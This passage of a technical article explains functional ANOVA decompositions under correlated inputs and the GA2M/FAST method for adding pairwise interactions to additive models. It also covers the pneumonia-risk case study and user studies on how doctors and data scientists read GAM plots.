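Continuous inputs can produce a much larger difference between the two methods. Let F(x) = x₁x₂, where both inputs have a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The average of the product is ρ, so this is the constant. The main effects turn out to have the form a(xᵢ² − 1), which averages zero, and the interaction is what remains:

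f₁₂ = x₁x₂ − ρ − a(x₁² − 1) − a(x₂² − 1)

The integral condition determines a. Among cases with a given x₁, the other input has mean ρx₁ and variance 1 − ρ². In these cases x₁x₂ averages ρx₁², and x₂² − 1 averages ρ²(x₁² − 1). The average of the interaction at this value of x₁ is therefore

(ρ − a − aρ²)(x₁² − 1)

This is zero at every x₁ only if a = ρ/(1 + ρ²). By symmetry, the same value satisfies the condition for x₂.

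The variance of the product is 1 + ρ², and that of the additive part is 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²). The two main effects together therefore explain 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)² of the product's variance.

| Correlation ρ | Coefficient a | Additive part's share of variance | Interaction's share | Partial dependence on either input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | Flat |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 30% | 70% | Flat |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 64% | 36% | Flat |
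| 0.9 | 0.50 | 99% | 1% | Flat |

F has the same formula in every row, but it goes from a pure interaction to an almost additive function as the correlation rises. Positively correlated inputs usually have the same sign when either is far from zero, so their product is usually positive there. A U-shaped curve for each input captures this pattern. Partial dependence fixes x₁ at, say, 2 and averages 2x₂ over all values of x₂. The result is 0 whatever the correlation, because x₂ has mean 0.

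Partial dependence describes how the prediction changes when x₁ changes with x₂ held fixed. Increasing x₁ raises the prediction if x₂ is positive and lowers it if x₂ is negative, so the average effect is zero. The weighted decomposition instead describes how well a sum of separate curves for x₁ and x₂ can reproduce the function's predictions for the kinds of cases that occur in the data.

When ρ is 0.5, the additive part equals 2.9 at both (2, 2) and (2, −2), while the product is 4 at the first point and −4 at the second. The large error at (2, −2) has little weight because cases near (2, 2) are about 200 times as common. For summarising the model's predictions on existing cases, the U-shaped curves are more informative than a flat line. But they would badly mislead someone who plans to change x₁ while holding x₂ fixed, or to use the model where the inputs are no longer correlated.

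Apley discusses the same product when he compares partial dependence with his own method, accumulated local effects. He doubts that main effects mean much when a strong interaction coincides with dependent inputs, and advises against interpreting them in isolation. The product supports this advice. At ρ = 0.5, 36 percent of the variance is left in the interaction, and the additive curves alone would be badly wrong wherever both inputs are far from zero and have opposite signs.

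Correlation changes the curves only because this function contains an interaction. For F(x) = x₁ + x₂, the weighted decomposition gives each input a straight line with slope 1 at any correlation, because a sum of one-input curves already satisfies all the conditions. Averaging F over the cases with a given x₁ would give a slope of 1.5 at ρ = 0.5, because x₂ tends to be higher when x₁ is higher.

The example also shows why variance shares become harder to assign. At ρ = 0.5, each main effect has a variance of 0.32 and the interaction has a variance of 0.45. These add up to 1.09, but the variance of F is 1.25. The missing 0.16 is twice the covariance between the two main effects. It belongs to both inputs jointly, and the decomposition has no rule for dividing it between them.

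### Estimating the components

With independent inputs, an analyst can estimate one main effect by averaging and ignore the rest of the function. In the weighted version, estimating even one main effect must account for functions of many other inputs. For example, the interaction between x₂ and x₃ may be correlated with x₁, so a calculation that left it out could attribute part of it to x₁. Statisticians call these other functions nuisance parameters, because the calculation has to include them even though they are not of interest. Hooker's 2007 article proposes an estimation scheme for this situation.

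The simplest form of the calculation uses a grid. The analyst chooses several values of each input, runs the model on every combination, and weights each combination by an estimate of how common it is in the data. A constrained least-squares fit then finds all the components at once. *functionalANOVA*, an R package based on Hooker's article, takes a user-supplied function for estimating the weights and returns the estimated effects at each grid point. A full grid is practical only for a few inputs, since ten values for each of eight inputs make 100 million combinations.

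The other difficulty is estimating the joint density of the inputs, or how common each combination of their values is. With many inputs, this requires far more data than estimating each input's distribution separately. Hooker (2004), in *Diagnosing extrapolation*, had already proposed a method that estimates densities with decision trees. Apley regards both the density estimate and the need to solve for all components simultaneously as serious practical drawbacks, and his accumulated local effects require neither. Lengerich and colleagues compared several simple density estimates and found that the choice could change the resulting effects, sometimes dramatically. A plot of a main effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which density the analyst used for the weights.

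Hooker demonstrated his method on machine learning models. Ferrere and colleagues applied a newer estimator of the same decomposition to several kinds of model trained on the California house price data, which has 20,640 rows and eight inputs. They measured how much of the variance in each model's predictions the low-order components reproduced.

| Model of California house prices | Highest order in the decomposition | Variance of predictions reproduced |
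|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2 | 86% |
| Neural network | 1 | 88% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (a GA2M) | 2 | 89% |
| Neural additive model (a GAM built from neural networks) | 1 | 94% |

The last two rows show how accurate the estimator is. A GA2M has no interactions above pairs and a neural additive model has no interactions at all, so an exact decomposition would reproduce both fully. The estimator missed 11 percent of one and 6 percent of the other. Much of the 14 percent it missed for XGBoost may therefore be estimation error, so that figure does not show how large the model's higher-order interactions are.

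### What the decomposition promises

If the density satisfies the conditions for uniqueness, every function with finite variance has exactly one weighted decomposition. The components add up to the function, and no interaction contains anything that a function of fewer of its inputs could express. Two models that make identical predictions therefore have identical components under the same weights, even if they were built differently.

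Components of order three or more can be large, as the product of ten inputs in the previous section showed. Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced more than 80 percent of the variance on all six data sets they studied, but they note that this does not exclude higher-order effects. An analyst has to measure what these terms leave out for each model.

The components also do not support causal claims. They describe the fitted function, which may reflect how the data arose. For example, if doctors prescribe a blood-pressure drug mainly to patients with severe hypertension, and the training data do not record severity, a model may predict higher blood pressure for patients on the drug even if the drug works. The decomposition would reproduce this pattern.

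The components also depend on the population. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have standard normal distributions in two populations, with a correlation of 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The function x₁x₂ then has an average output of 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and its main effects change from flat lines to U-shaped curves. The function and the distribution of each input on its own are the same in both populations. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) concerns this kind of comparison, for which analysts might use functional ANOVA or accumulated local effects.

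Keeping only the low-order components does not always give the best low-order approximation. It does when the inputs are independent, and with two dependent inputs the main effects still form the best additive approximation, but with three or more dependent inputs they may not. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let x₃ equal their product 95 percent of the time and the negative of their product otherwise. The function x₁x₂ is then a pure interaction, with all three main effects zero, but the additive function 0.9x₃ explains 81 percent of its variance because x₃ is nearly a copy of the product. Finding the most accurate model made only of curves and surfaces therefore requires fitting those curves and surfaces directly.

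## Adding pairs of inputs to additive models, 2012 to 2013

An analyst who fits an additive model directly has to choose a type of curve for each input. Statisticians mostly used splines, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), Lou, Caruana and Gehrke compared splines with curves built from decision trees on twelve data sets. The trees gave more accurate GAMs, but models with interactions still did better on most data sets. A year later, with Hooker as a co-author, they added pairs of inputs to close this gap in accuracy.

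### The best additive models in 2012

A decision tree that splits only on age divides the range of ages into a few intervals and assigns one value to each. Adding hundreds of these trees produces a curve made of many small steps. Because each tree uses a single input, the model stays additive however large the trees are.

The most accurate method was a form of gradient boosting that updates the curve for each input in turn. At every step, Lou and colleagues averaged 100 trees, each grown on a different random sample of the rows. This averaging, called bagging, makes the curves less sensitive to a few unusual rows.

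The table gives the mean test errors relative to a GAM with splines. It covers five regression data sets, where the output is a number, and six classification data sets, where the output is yes or no.

| Model | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (logistic regression for yes/no outputs) | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| GAM with splines | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GAM with boosted and bagged trees | 0.95 | 0.94 |
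| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Trees with two to four leaves worked best. On a data set on multi-user computer activity, the RMSE was 2.59 with two leaves and 4.16 with sixteen, because the larger trees overfitted. Splines, by contrast, smoothed over abrupt changes. Lou and colleagues point out that such changes are common. Water boils at a distinct temperature, for example, and lenders and doctors often use cut-offs. On a data set of 1,030 concrete samples, trees reduced the RMSE for predicted strength from 5.67 to 4.89, slightly below the random forest's 4.98.

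The remaining gap between the best GAM and the forest varied widely across data sets. On an insurance data set, the GAM's error rate was 5.95 percent and the forest's was 5.97 percent. On Letter, where the task is to tell whether a printed letter comes from the first or second half of the alphabet, the error rates were 17.2 percent for the GAM and 6.2 percent for the forest. Lou and colleagues attributed the gap to interactions. They suggested that adding a few carefully chosen pairs of inputs might narrow it while keeping the model readable, since people can still read a plot of two inputs.

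### Choosing the pairs

In 2013, Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, introduced the GA2M. With the constant written out, its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum runs over selected pairs only. For example, the function log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃ needs a surface for x₂ and x₃ but no other, because its first term equals 2 log x₁ + log x₃.

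Finding the right pairs is difficult because there can be so many: 10 inputs form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 5,000 form about 12.5 million. Lou and colleagues first describe a greedy algorithm that would be accurate but slow. It fits the best model with main effects only and computes the residuals. It then fits a surface to the residuals for every pair and keeps the pair that reduces the error most. It refits the whole model, including all the curves, and searches again among the remaining pairs. It stops when a new pair no longer improves accuracy.

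Refitting helps correct mistakes. If x₁ is highly correlated with x₃ in the example above, the algorithm may choose the pair x₁ and x₂ before it finds x₂ and x₃. Once the true pair is in the model, refitting reduces the false one to a minor term.

But the cost is enormous. Adding 50 pairs to a model with 100 inputs would mean fitting about 246,000 surfaces and refitting the entire model 50 times. Lou and colleagues therefore made three shortcuts:

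- They replaced the full surface for each candidate pair with a very crude model, which is the basis of the FAST algorithm.
- They fitted the model in two stages. The first stage fits the main effects, and the second leaves them unchanged and fits the pairs to the residuals.
- For large data sets, they ranked all the pairs only once, after the first stage, and fitted the top K together. The analyst chooses K according to the computing power available.

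### How FAST scores a pair

FAST divides the range of each input into b bins that hold about the same number of rows. For each pair of inputs, it places one cut on each input, at the edge of a bin. The two cuts divide the rows into four cells, and the crude model predicts the mean residual in each cell. FAST tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. It then ranks the pairs by that error, from smallest to largest.

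Suppose that 400 rows fall into four cells of 100 rows each, with these mean residuals:

| | x₂ low | x₂ high | All x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ high | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| All x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predicting the mean m of n residuals, instead of zero, reduces the sum of their squares by nm². Each cell reduces it by 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the four cells together reduce it by 100. A cut on x₁ alone gives two groups of 200 rows, each with a mean residual of zero, so it doesn't reduce the error. The same is true of a cut on x₂ alone.

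FAST works on residuals because otherwise the four cells would also reflect main effects, and a pair could score highly just because one of its inputs has a steep curve. When the additive model fits as well as it can under squared error, its residuals average zero at every value of each input. Hierarchical orthogonality requires the same of a pairwise interaction, so any pattern in the four cells should be interaction or noise.

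### Why the search is quick

FAST goes through all N rows once per pair of inputs, whereas a simple program would do so for every combination of cuts. For each combination of bins, FAST records the number of rows and the sum of their residuals. It uses these to build running totals for the cell where both inputs are low. Moving a cut by one bin changes the total by an amount it has already computed, so each new total takes only a few additions.

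Subtraction gives the sums for the other three cells. In the example, the residuals sum to +50 in the cell where both inputs are low. The residuals for all rows with low x₁ sum to 0, so those in the cell with low x₁ and high x₂ must sum to −50. The same calculation for x₂ gives −50 for the cell with high x₁ and low x₂. Because the overall sum is 0, the last cell has +50. Subtraction also gives the counts for these cells.

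The reduction in squared error is then

Σ S²/n

over the four cells, where S is the sum of the residuals in a cell and n is its number of rows. In the example, this is 4 × 2,500/100 = 100, as before. The calculation takes the same time for any pair of cuts, however many rows the table has.

The work for one pair is O(b² + N), so it grows in proportion to the number of bin combinations plus the number of rows. With 8 bins per input and 10,000 rows, there are 49 combinations of cuts. The simple program would read 490,000 rows, while FAST reads 10,000 and then does a few operations for each combination.

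### Fitting the surfaces

Four cells are enough to rank the pairs, but the finished surfaces need more detail. The second stage uses boosting, as for the curves, to build each surface from many small models, each with three cuts. One cut divides the first input. The other two divide the second input, one where the first input is below its cut and the other where it is above. The program also tries the two inputs with their roles swapped and keeps the better fit.

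An ordinary decision tree would be a poor choice here. It picks its first split by how much that split alone reduces the error, and after the first stage no split on a single input helps. With the mean residuals in the table above, the first split would be essentially random, even though a suitable pair of splits removes a quarter of the squared error.

Lou and colleagues used 256 bins per input for the curves and surfaces and only 8 for the ranking. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used GA2M in Microsoft's software package InterpretML, still uses both constructions. One of its developers explains in *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub that FAST still uses cuts that cross, and that the surfaces still use one cut on one input and, on each side of it, a separate cut on the other. InterpretML now defaults to 1,024 bins for curves and 64 for surfaces.

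### The cost of freezing the curves

Leaving the curves unchanged in the second stage does no harm if the main effects and interactions are uncorrelated. If the inputs are dependent, the curve for one input can fit part of an interaction between two others, and the second stage may be unable to correct this.

In the example at the end of the previous section, the function is x₁x₂ and x₃ is nearly a copy of it, so the first stage fits 0.9x₃. If the second stage then fits only the pair x₁ and x₂, its best fit to the residuals is 0.19x₁x₂. The resulting model, 0.9x₃ + 0.19x₁x₂, leaves 15 percent of the variance unexplained. Fitting all the terms together would give x₁x₂ exactly, with no curve for x₃.

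Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, found a similar effect in simulations. One test function has ten relevant inputs with main effects and a product term for each of the 45 pairs. They compared an EBM, fitted in two stages, with their own method, which alternates between fitting curves and fitting surfaces. The table shows the mean squared test error. No model could get below 0.25, the part due to random noise.

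| Correlation between inputs | Rows | EBM, two stages | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.320 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 0.263 | 0.261 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.891 | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.690 | 0.270 |

Both methods identified all 45 pairs, so the choice of pairs cannot explain the difference. The difference remained with ten times as many rows. Freezing the curves may not account for all of it, because the two methods also use different kinds of trees. However, Hu and colleagues tried their own method with a single round, and report that alternating between fitting the curves and the pairs was important, especially with correlated inputs.

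### Does FAST find the right pairs?

Only with artificial data does an analyst know for certain which inputs interact. Lou and colleagues used a function of ten inputs from Hooker's 2004 paper:

F(x) = π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − sin⁻¹(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇

The function contains eleven interacting pairs, and x₆ has no effect. With 10,000 rows, the ten pairs that FAST ranked highest all interact. FAST ranked the eleventh, x₈ and x₁₀, below a pair that does not. The interaction between x₈ and x₁₀ is very weak because both inputs vary only between 0.6 and 1. Sorokina and colleagues had dropped x₈ from their analysis because it had almost no effect on the output.

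Their method, which Lou and colleagues call Grove, ranked all eleven pairs correctly in the 2013 test. A standard statistical test of the interaction terms in a spline model did too. But Grove took almost a week, because it trains a separate restricted model for every pair. FAST took about 10 seconds, most of it spent fitting the additive model. FAST missed one pair, but that pair hardly affects the output, so the time saved easily justifies the error.

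FAST ranked pairs much less accurately when there were many inputs. Lou and colleagues generated random functions with known interactions and measured average precision, which is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one. With 10 inputs and a million rows, FAST usually scored 1. With 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, it needed at least a million rows to exceed 0.7. When there are more pairs than rows, some false pairs will fit the noise better than weak true pairs fit the signal. About 8 bins gave the best results. With fewer bins, FAST misses some patterns, and with more, it is more likely to fit noise.

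The four-cell model can also miss an interaction that switches between positive and negative several times across the range of each input, like the squares of a chessboard, because any two cuts leave large cells in which the residuals mostly cancel. Hu and colleagues included two interactions based on sine waves in one of their simulated functions, and FAST missed both when the inputs were correlated at 0.5. Newer filters fit a more flexible small model to each pair of inputs. For example, *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses trees that contain a curve in each leaf.

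### Correlated inputs and false pairs

If x₁ and x₂ interact and x₆ is nearly a copy of x₁, FAST will probably report both x₁ with x₂ and x₆ with x₂, because it examines each pair separately. Grove makes the opposite error and misses both pairs. When it forbids an interaction between x₁ and x₂, the restricted model can use x₆ in place of x₁ and predict just as well, and the same is true with x₁ and x₆ swapped. Sorokina and colleagues therefore removed redundant inputs before looking for interactions.

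Lou and colleagues argue that a few false pairs are acceptable because the second stage can correct them. They repeated the test with Hooker's function, but correlated x₆ with x₁ at 0.5 in one data set and 0.95 in another, and passed the top 20 pairs to the second stage. The false pair x₂ and x₆ had some weight at first, but that weight shrank quickly as boosting continued.

This remedy works only if the true pair is also on the list, because the second stage can shrink a false pair but cannot add a true one that FAST left out. In another of Hu and colleagues' simulations, eight pairs interacted and the models could include ten. With a correlation of 0.5, false pairs that stood in for the strong interactions took some of the ten places, and two weaker true pairs were left out. The same two were missing with both 50,000 and 500,000 rows. A longer list would make such omissions less likely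 but would add more plots.

### Ten data sets

The main experiment compared GA2Ms with GAMs and random forests on ten real data sets, using 80 percent of the rows for training and 20 percent for testing. The GA2Ms included every pair when there were few inputs, and otherwise the 1,000 pairs that FAST ranked highest. Errors are given as RMSE for the first five data sets, each in its own units, and as error rates in percent for the other five.

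| Data set | Pairs in the GA2M | GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (aircraft control) | 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CompAct (computer activity) | 210 | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Pole (telecommunications) | 1,000 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| CalHousing (California house prices) | 28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| MSLR10k (web search) | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 1,000 | 5.09 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
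| Gisette (feature-selection contest) | 1,000 | 3.95 | 2.91 | 3.25 |
| Magic | 45 | 14.85 | 13.88 | 12.45 |
| Letter | 120 | 17.84 | 8.62 | 6.16 |
| Physics (data-mining contest) | 1,000 | 28.83 | 28.20 | 28.48 |
| Mean relative to the GAM, regression | | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mean relative to the GAM, classification | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On average, the GA2Ms came within two percentage points of the forests on this relative scale, which surprised Lou and colleagues. The GA2Ms had lower error than the forests on Pole, Gisette and Physics, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On Letter, adding pairs halved the GAM's error rate, but the GA2M still made 40 percent more mistakes than the forest. This GA2M already included all 120 pairs, so a better choice of pairs could not have helped. On Magic, adding all 45 pairs closed only 40 percent of the gap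 between the GAM and the forest.

One data set in each group strongly affects the averages. Without Pole, the regression means would be 0.93 for GA2Ms and 0.91 for forests. Without Letter, both classification means would be 0.90. So a plain GAM was already fairly close on most of the data sets, and adding pairs made a large difference on only a few.

Random forests were also not the most accurate models available. In the 2012 study, Additive Groves, the tree ensemble used in Sorokina and colleagues' method, had a mean error of 0.86 on the regression data sets, compared with 0.88 for random forests. On the concrete data, its RMSE was 4.25, compared with 4.98 for the forest. The 2013 results therefore show that GA2Ms could nearly match a strong standard method of the time, but higher-order interactions could still matter. Researchers have since compared GA2Ms with newer and stronger models.

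Lou and colleagues attribute the good results to a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a model cannot represent the true function, and variance is the error that comes from fitting a limited sample. A GA2M cannot represent interactions among three or more inputs, which adds bias, but it has much less to estimate than an unrestricted model, which lowers its variance. If there are too few data to estimate those interactions well, leaving them out may not reduce accuracy. This would explain why GA2Ms had lower errors than forests on three data sets, but the 2013 experiments did not measure bias and variance separately.

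To check whether the choice of pairs mattered, they also replaced FAST's 1,000 pairs with random ones or with pairs of inputs that had strong main effects. The difference was clearest on Physics, where random pairs left the error rate at 28.8 percent, the same as without any pairs, and FAST's pairs lowered it to 28.2. On MSLR10k, random pairs did as well as FAST to two decimal places. On Pole, random pairs reached 11.37, not far from FAST's 10.59, but Pole has only about 1,100 pairs, so any selection of 1,000 includes most of them.

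### A thousand heat maps

Lou and colleagues wrote in 2012 that even linear models lose intelligibility when they have hundreds of terms. Half of the GA2Ms in the 2013 experiment had 1,000 surfaces. One of these, the model for MSLR10k, also had 136 curves, and looking at each plot for one minute would take about 19 hours.

They ranked the terms by importance so that readers can start with the strongest. A term's importance is its standard deviation over the data, which equals √E[fᵤ²] because every term averages zero. For a straight line wx, where x has a variance of 1, this is the absolute value of w, so the measure extends the usual reading of weights in linear regression. The 2012 paper had also suggested deleting weak terms and refitting the rest.

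A ranking shows where to look first, but the low-ranked terms can still matter in total. If 990 uncorrelated terms have a standard deviation of 0.01 each, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.31, as much as one strong term. A reader who has seen only the ten strongest surfaces could therefore be wrong about why the model gave a particular prediction. If the analyst deletes the weak terms, the remaining plots show the whole model, and the analyst can measure how much accuracy is lost. The 2013 paper doesn't report this loss. Its accuracy results for the five larger data sets are for models with 1,000 pairs, which is more than a person could realistically read in full.

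In a case study, Lou and colleagues plotted the ten strongest curves and ten strongest surfaces for MSLR10k, where the task is to predict how relevant a web page is to a search query. They were surprised that BM25, a formula that search engineers usually consider one of the more powerful inputs, ranked only 70th. BM25 may still be important, because it may share its effect with correlated inputs. They considered the plots intelligible to experts and engineers but did not test this with users.

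## Reading and correcting a model: pneumonia risk in 2015 and later studies of users

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues applied GA2Ms to two medical data sets. One came from a 1990s project in which a readable model had exposed a pattern that could have harmed patients. The GA2M contained the same pattern, and its plots made the pattern easy to see and correct. Later studies tested whether doctors and data scientists understand such plots.

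### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, several institutions compared machine learning methods for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. With these predictions, hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes/no outcomes.

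Another method in the comparison produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with a history of asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that their risk fell below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might send these patients home, where their risk would be much higher.

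The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend against admitting them. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It also associated asthma with lower risk, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

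### The pneumonia model

Caruana and colleagues used a data set from this project with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent died. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The 46 inputs cover medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The GA2M has one term for each input and one for each of 10 pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs, which makes 56 terms.

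The table gives the AUC for this task and for the second, predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a form of boosting) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

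For pneumonia, the GA2M had the highest AUC, but the differences were small. The test set contains only about 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and the order of the models might change with other patients. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, and the GA2M achieved most of that gain. Its advantage over logistic regression came mainly from the curves. The logistic regression used age groups and other ranges chosen by medical experts, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Adding the ten pairs to the GAM raised the AUC by only 0.003.

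The asthma plot shows a lower risk for patients with asthma. An analyst can delete this term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

The plots also showed problems that the earlier project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where the data contain no values. Hospital staff had apparently entered 0 for every patient whose heart rate seemed normal, which was 91 percent of them. A reader who saw only the curve might conclude that heart rates of 40 and 120 are equally safe.

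### Predictions as exact sums

A GA2M is interpretable in the sense that a reader can see every term and add them up to get any prediction exactly. For pneumonia, an average risk of 10.86 percent corresponds to a constant of about −2.1 on the log-odds scale. Age 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other terms cancel out, the total is at least −0.75, which is a risk of death of at least 32 percent.

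Like the largest GA2Ms of 2013, the readmission model is too big to read in full. It has 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and was trained on 195,901 patients and tested on 100,823. Caruana and colleagues selected three patients and showed, for each, only the six terms that raised the risk most.

One patient with a predicted risk of 93 percent had been in hospital 40 times, 19 of them in the previous year, and had received large amounts of an antibiotic and a heart drug. The six largest terms add 1.49 to the log-odds. If the constant corresponds to the average readmission rate of 8.91 percent, all the terms together must add about 4.95, so these six account for only 30 percent of the difference between this patient and the average, and the other 4,450 account for the rest. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain the prediction. They estimate that often fewer than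 100 terms matter for a given patient, but even 100 are too many to hold in mind at once.

### Association and cause

The asthma term describes an association in the data, and whether it is a mistake depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should account for the fact that patients with asthma die less often. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients without intensive care. Caruana therefore considers the unedited model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before hospitals use it for admissions.

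The data cannot show how high the corrected asthma term should be, because most of the patients with asthma received intensive treatment, and withholding it to find out would be unethical. The new value has to come from medical judgement. Accuracy on the test set can't confirm it either. The test patients received the same treatment as the training patients, so a correction that makes the model safer for deciding admissions may well lower its AUC.

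Other patterns are harder to judge than the asthma pattern. The age curve is flat up to about 50, then rises, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement, which can change a person's health insurance and activity, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. But they note that these details could also come from overfitting, or from correlations and interactions with other variables, including unmeasured ones. Readers cannot tell from the plot alone which explanation is right. Adding or removing an input and retraining would also change some of the other curves, and different algorithms can produce different curves from the same data.

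### Removing an input or deleting a term

Removing the asthma input and retraining may not solve the problem, because correlated inputs could take over its role. Suppose asthma changes the score by −1, half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, and no patient without a wheeze does. A model trained without the asthma input would give wheezing a value of about −0.5. It would understate the risk for every patient who wheezes, including those without asthma, and no plot would show asthma.

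For this reason, Caruana recommends keeping potentially harmful inputs in the model during training. In *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues trained EBMs to predict pregnancy complications from records of 158,629 births. Race was the second most important input for predicting stillbirth. Leaving it out would not necessarily make a model unbiased, because other inputs are correlated with it, so they also suggest including race in training and then setting its term to zero before anyone uses the model.

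This works better than leaving the input out, but it removes only the part of the effect in that term. The terms for correlated inputs may contain some of the rest. A pairwise interaction can also contain part of an input's main effect, so deleting only the curve may leave that part in place.

### Twelve doctors

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* did not test whether doctors could read the plots. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues tested this with twelve doctors at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany, in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020). Four of the doctors had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents.

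The GA2M predicted deaths in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Hegselmann and colleagues limited it to 34 inputs, 34 curves and 34 heat maps so that people could review it in a reasonable time. Its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.794 for logistic regression on the same inputs. A GA2M with all 714 inputs reached 0.872, so keeping the model small probably reduced its accuracy, although the confidence intervals overlap.

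The doctors watched a ten-minute video and then examined four curves and four heat maps. Half the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. For each plot, the doctors read off values, judged several statements as true or false (for example, that a breathing rate of around 20 per minute carries the lowest risk), and decided whether the plot should stay in the model.

| Measure | All doctors | Scientific background | Specialists | Residents |
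|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values read correctly | 91% | 89% | 100% | 84% |
| True/false statements judged correctly | 83% | 82% | 89% | 78% |
| Agreement on which plots to keep (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Guessing would give about 50 percent on the true/false statements. If the doctors guessed whenever they did not know, a score of 83 percent means they knew about two thirds of the answers. Their median confidence was nevertheless "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these plots, but warn that doctors may overestimate their understanding of them.

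The doctors hardly agreed on which plots to keep, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Some doctors accepted most plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the plots that matched their medical knowledge. A hospital's final model could therefore depend heavily on who reviews it.

Correlated inputs also made the model harder to read. The data included the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, and separate scores for its parts. Each score had its own curve, so a reviewer had to consider several curves together to judge the effect of a patient's level of consciousness.

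### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues first observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Six used a GAM from InterpretML, and five used SHAP, a package that divides each prediction of a finished model among its inputs. The task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

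Kaur and colleagues planted errors in the data. For 10 percent of the people with high incomes, they replaced the true age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a spike at 38 in the predictions. Only four of the eleven participants recognised a problem. One GAM user noticed the spike but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, although they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

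A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools. GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. The SHAP plots described a different model, a set of boosted trees with almost the same accuracy as the GAM.

Participants who could read a value from a plot did not always know what it meant. Kaur and colleagues asked participants to describe the plots' axes. The vertical axis of the single-input plots shows what an input adds to the score. For this axis, 1.9 percent of participants gave an accurate description, 7.5 percent gave a partly accurate one, 43 percent repeated the label, and 47.6 percent were wrong. These figures combine the users of both tools.

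About half of the participants saw plots with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs appear the most important. They were less confident in the model than the other participants were, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and gave lower ratings. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

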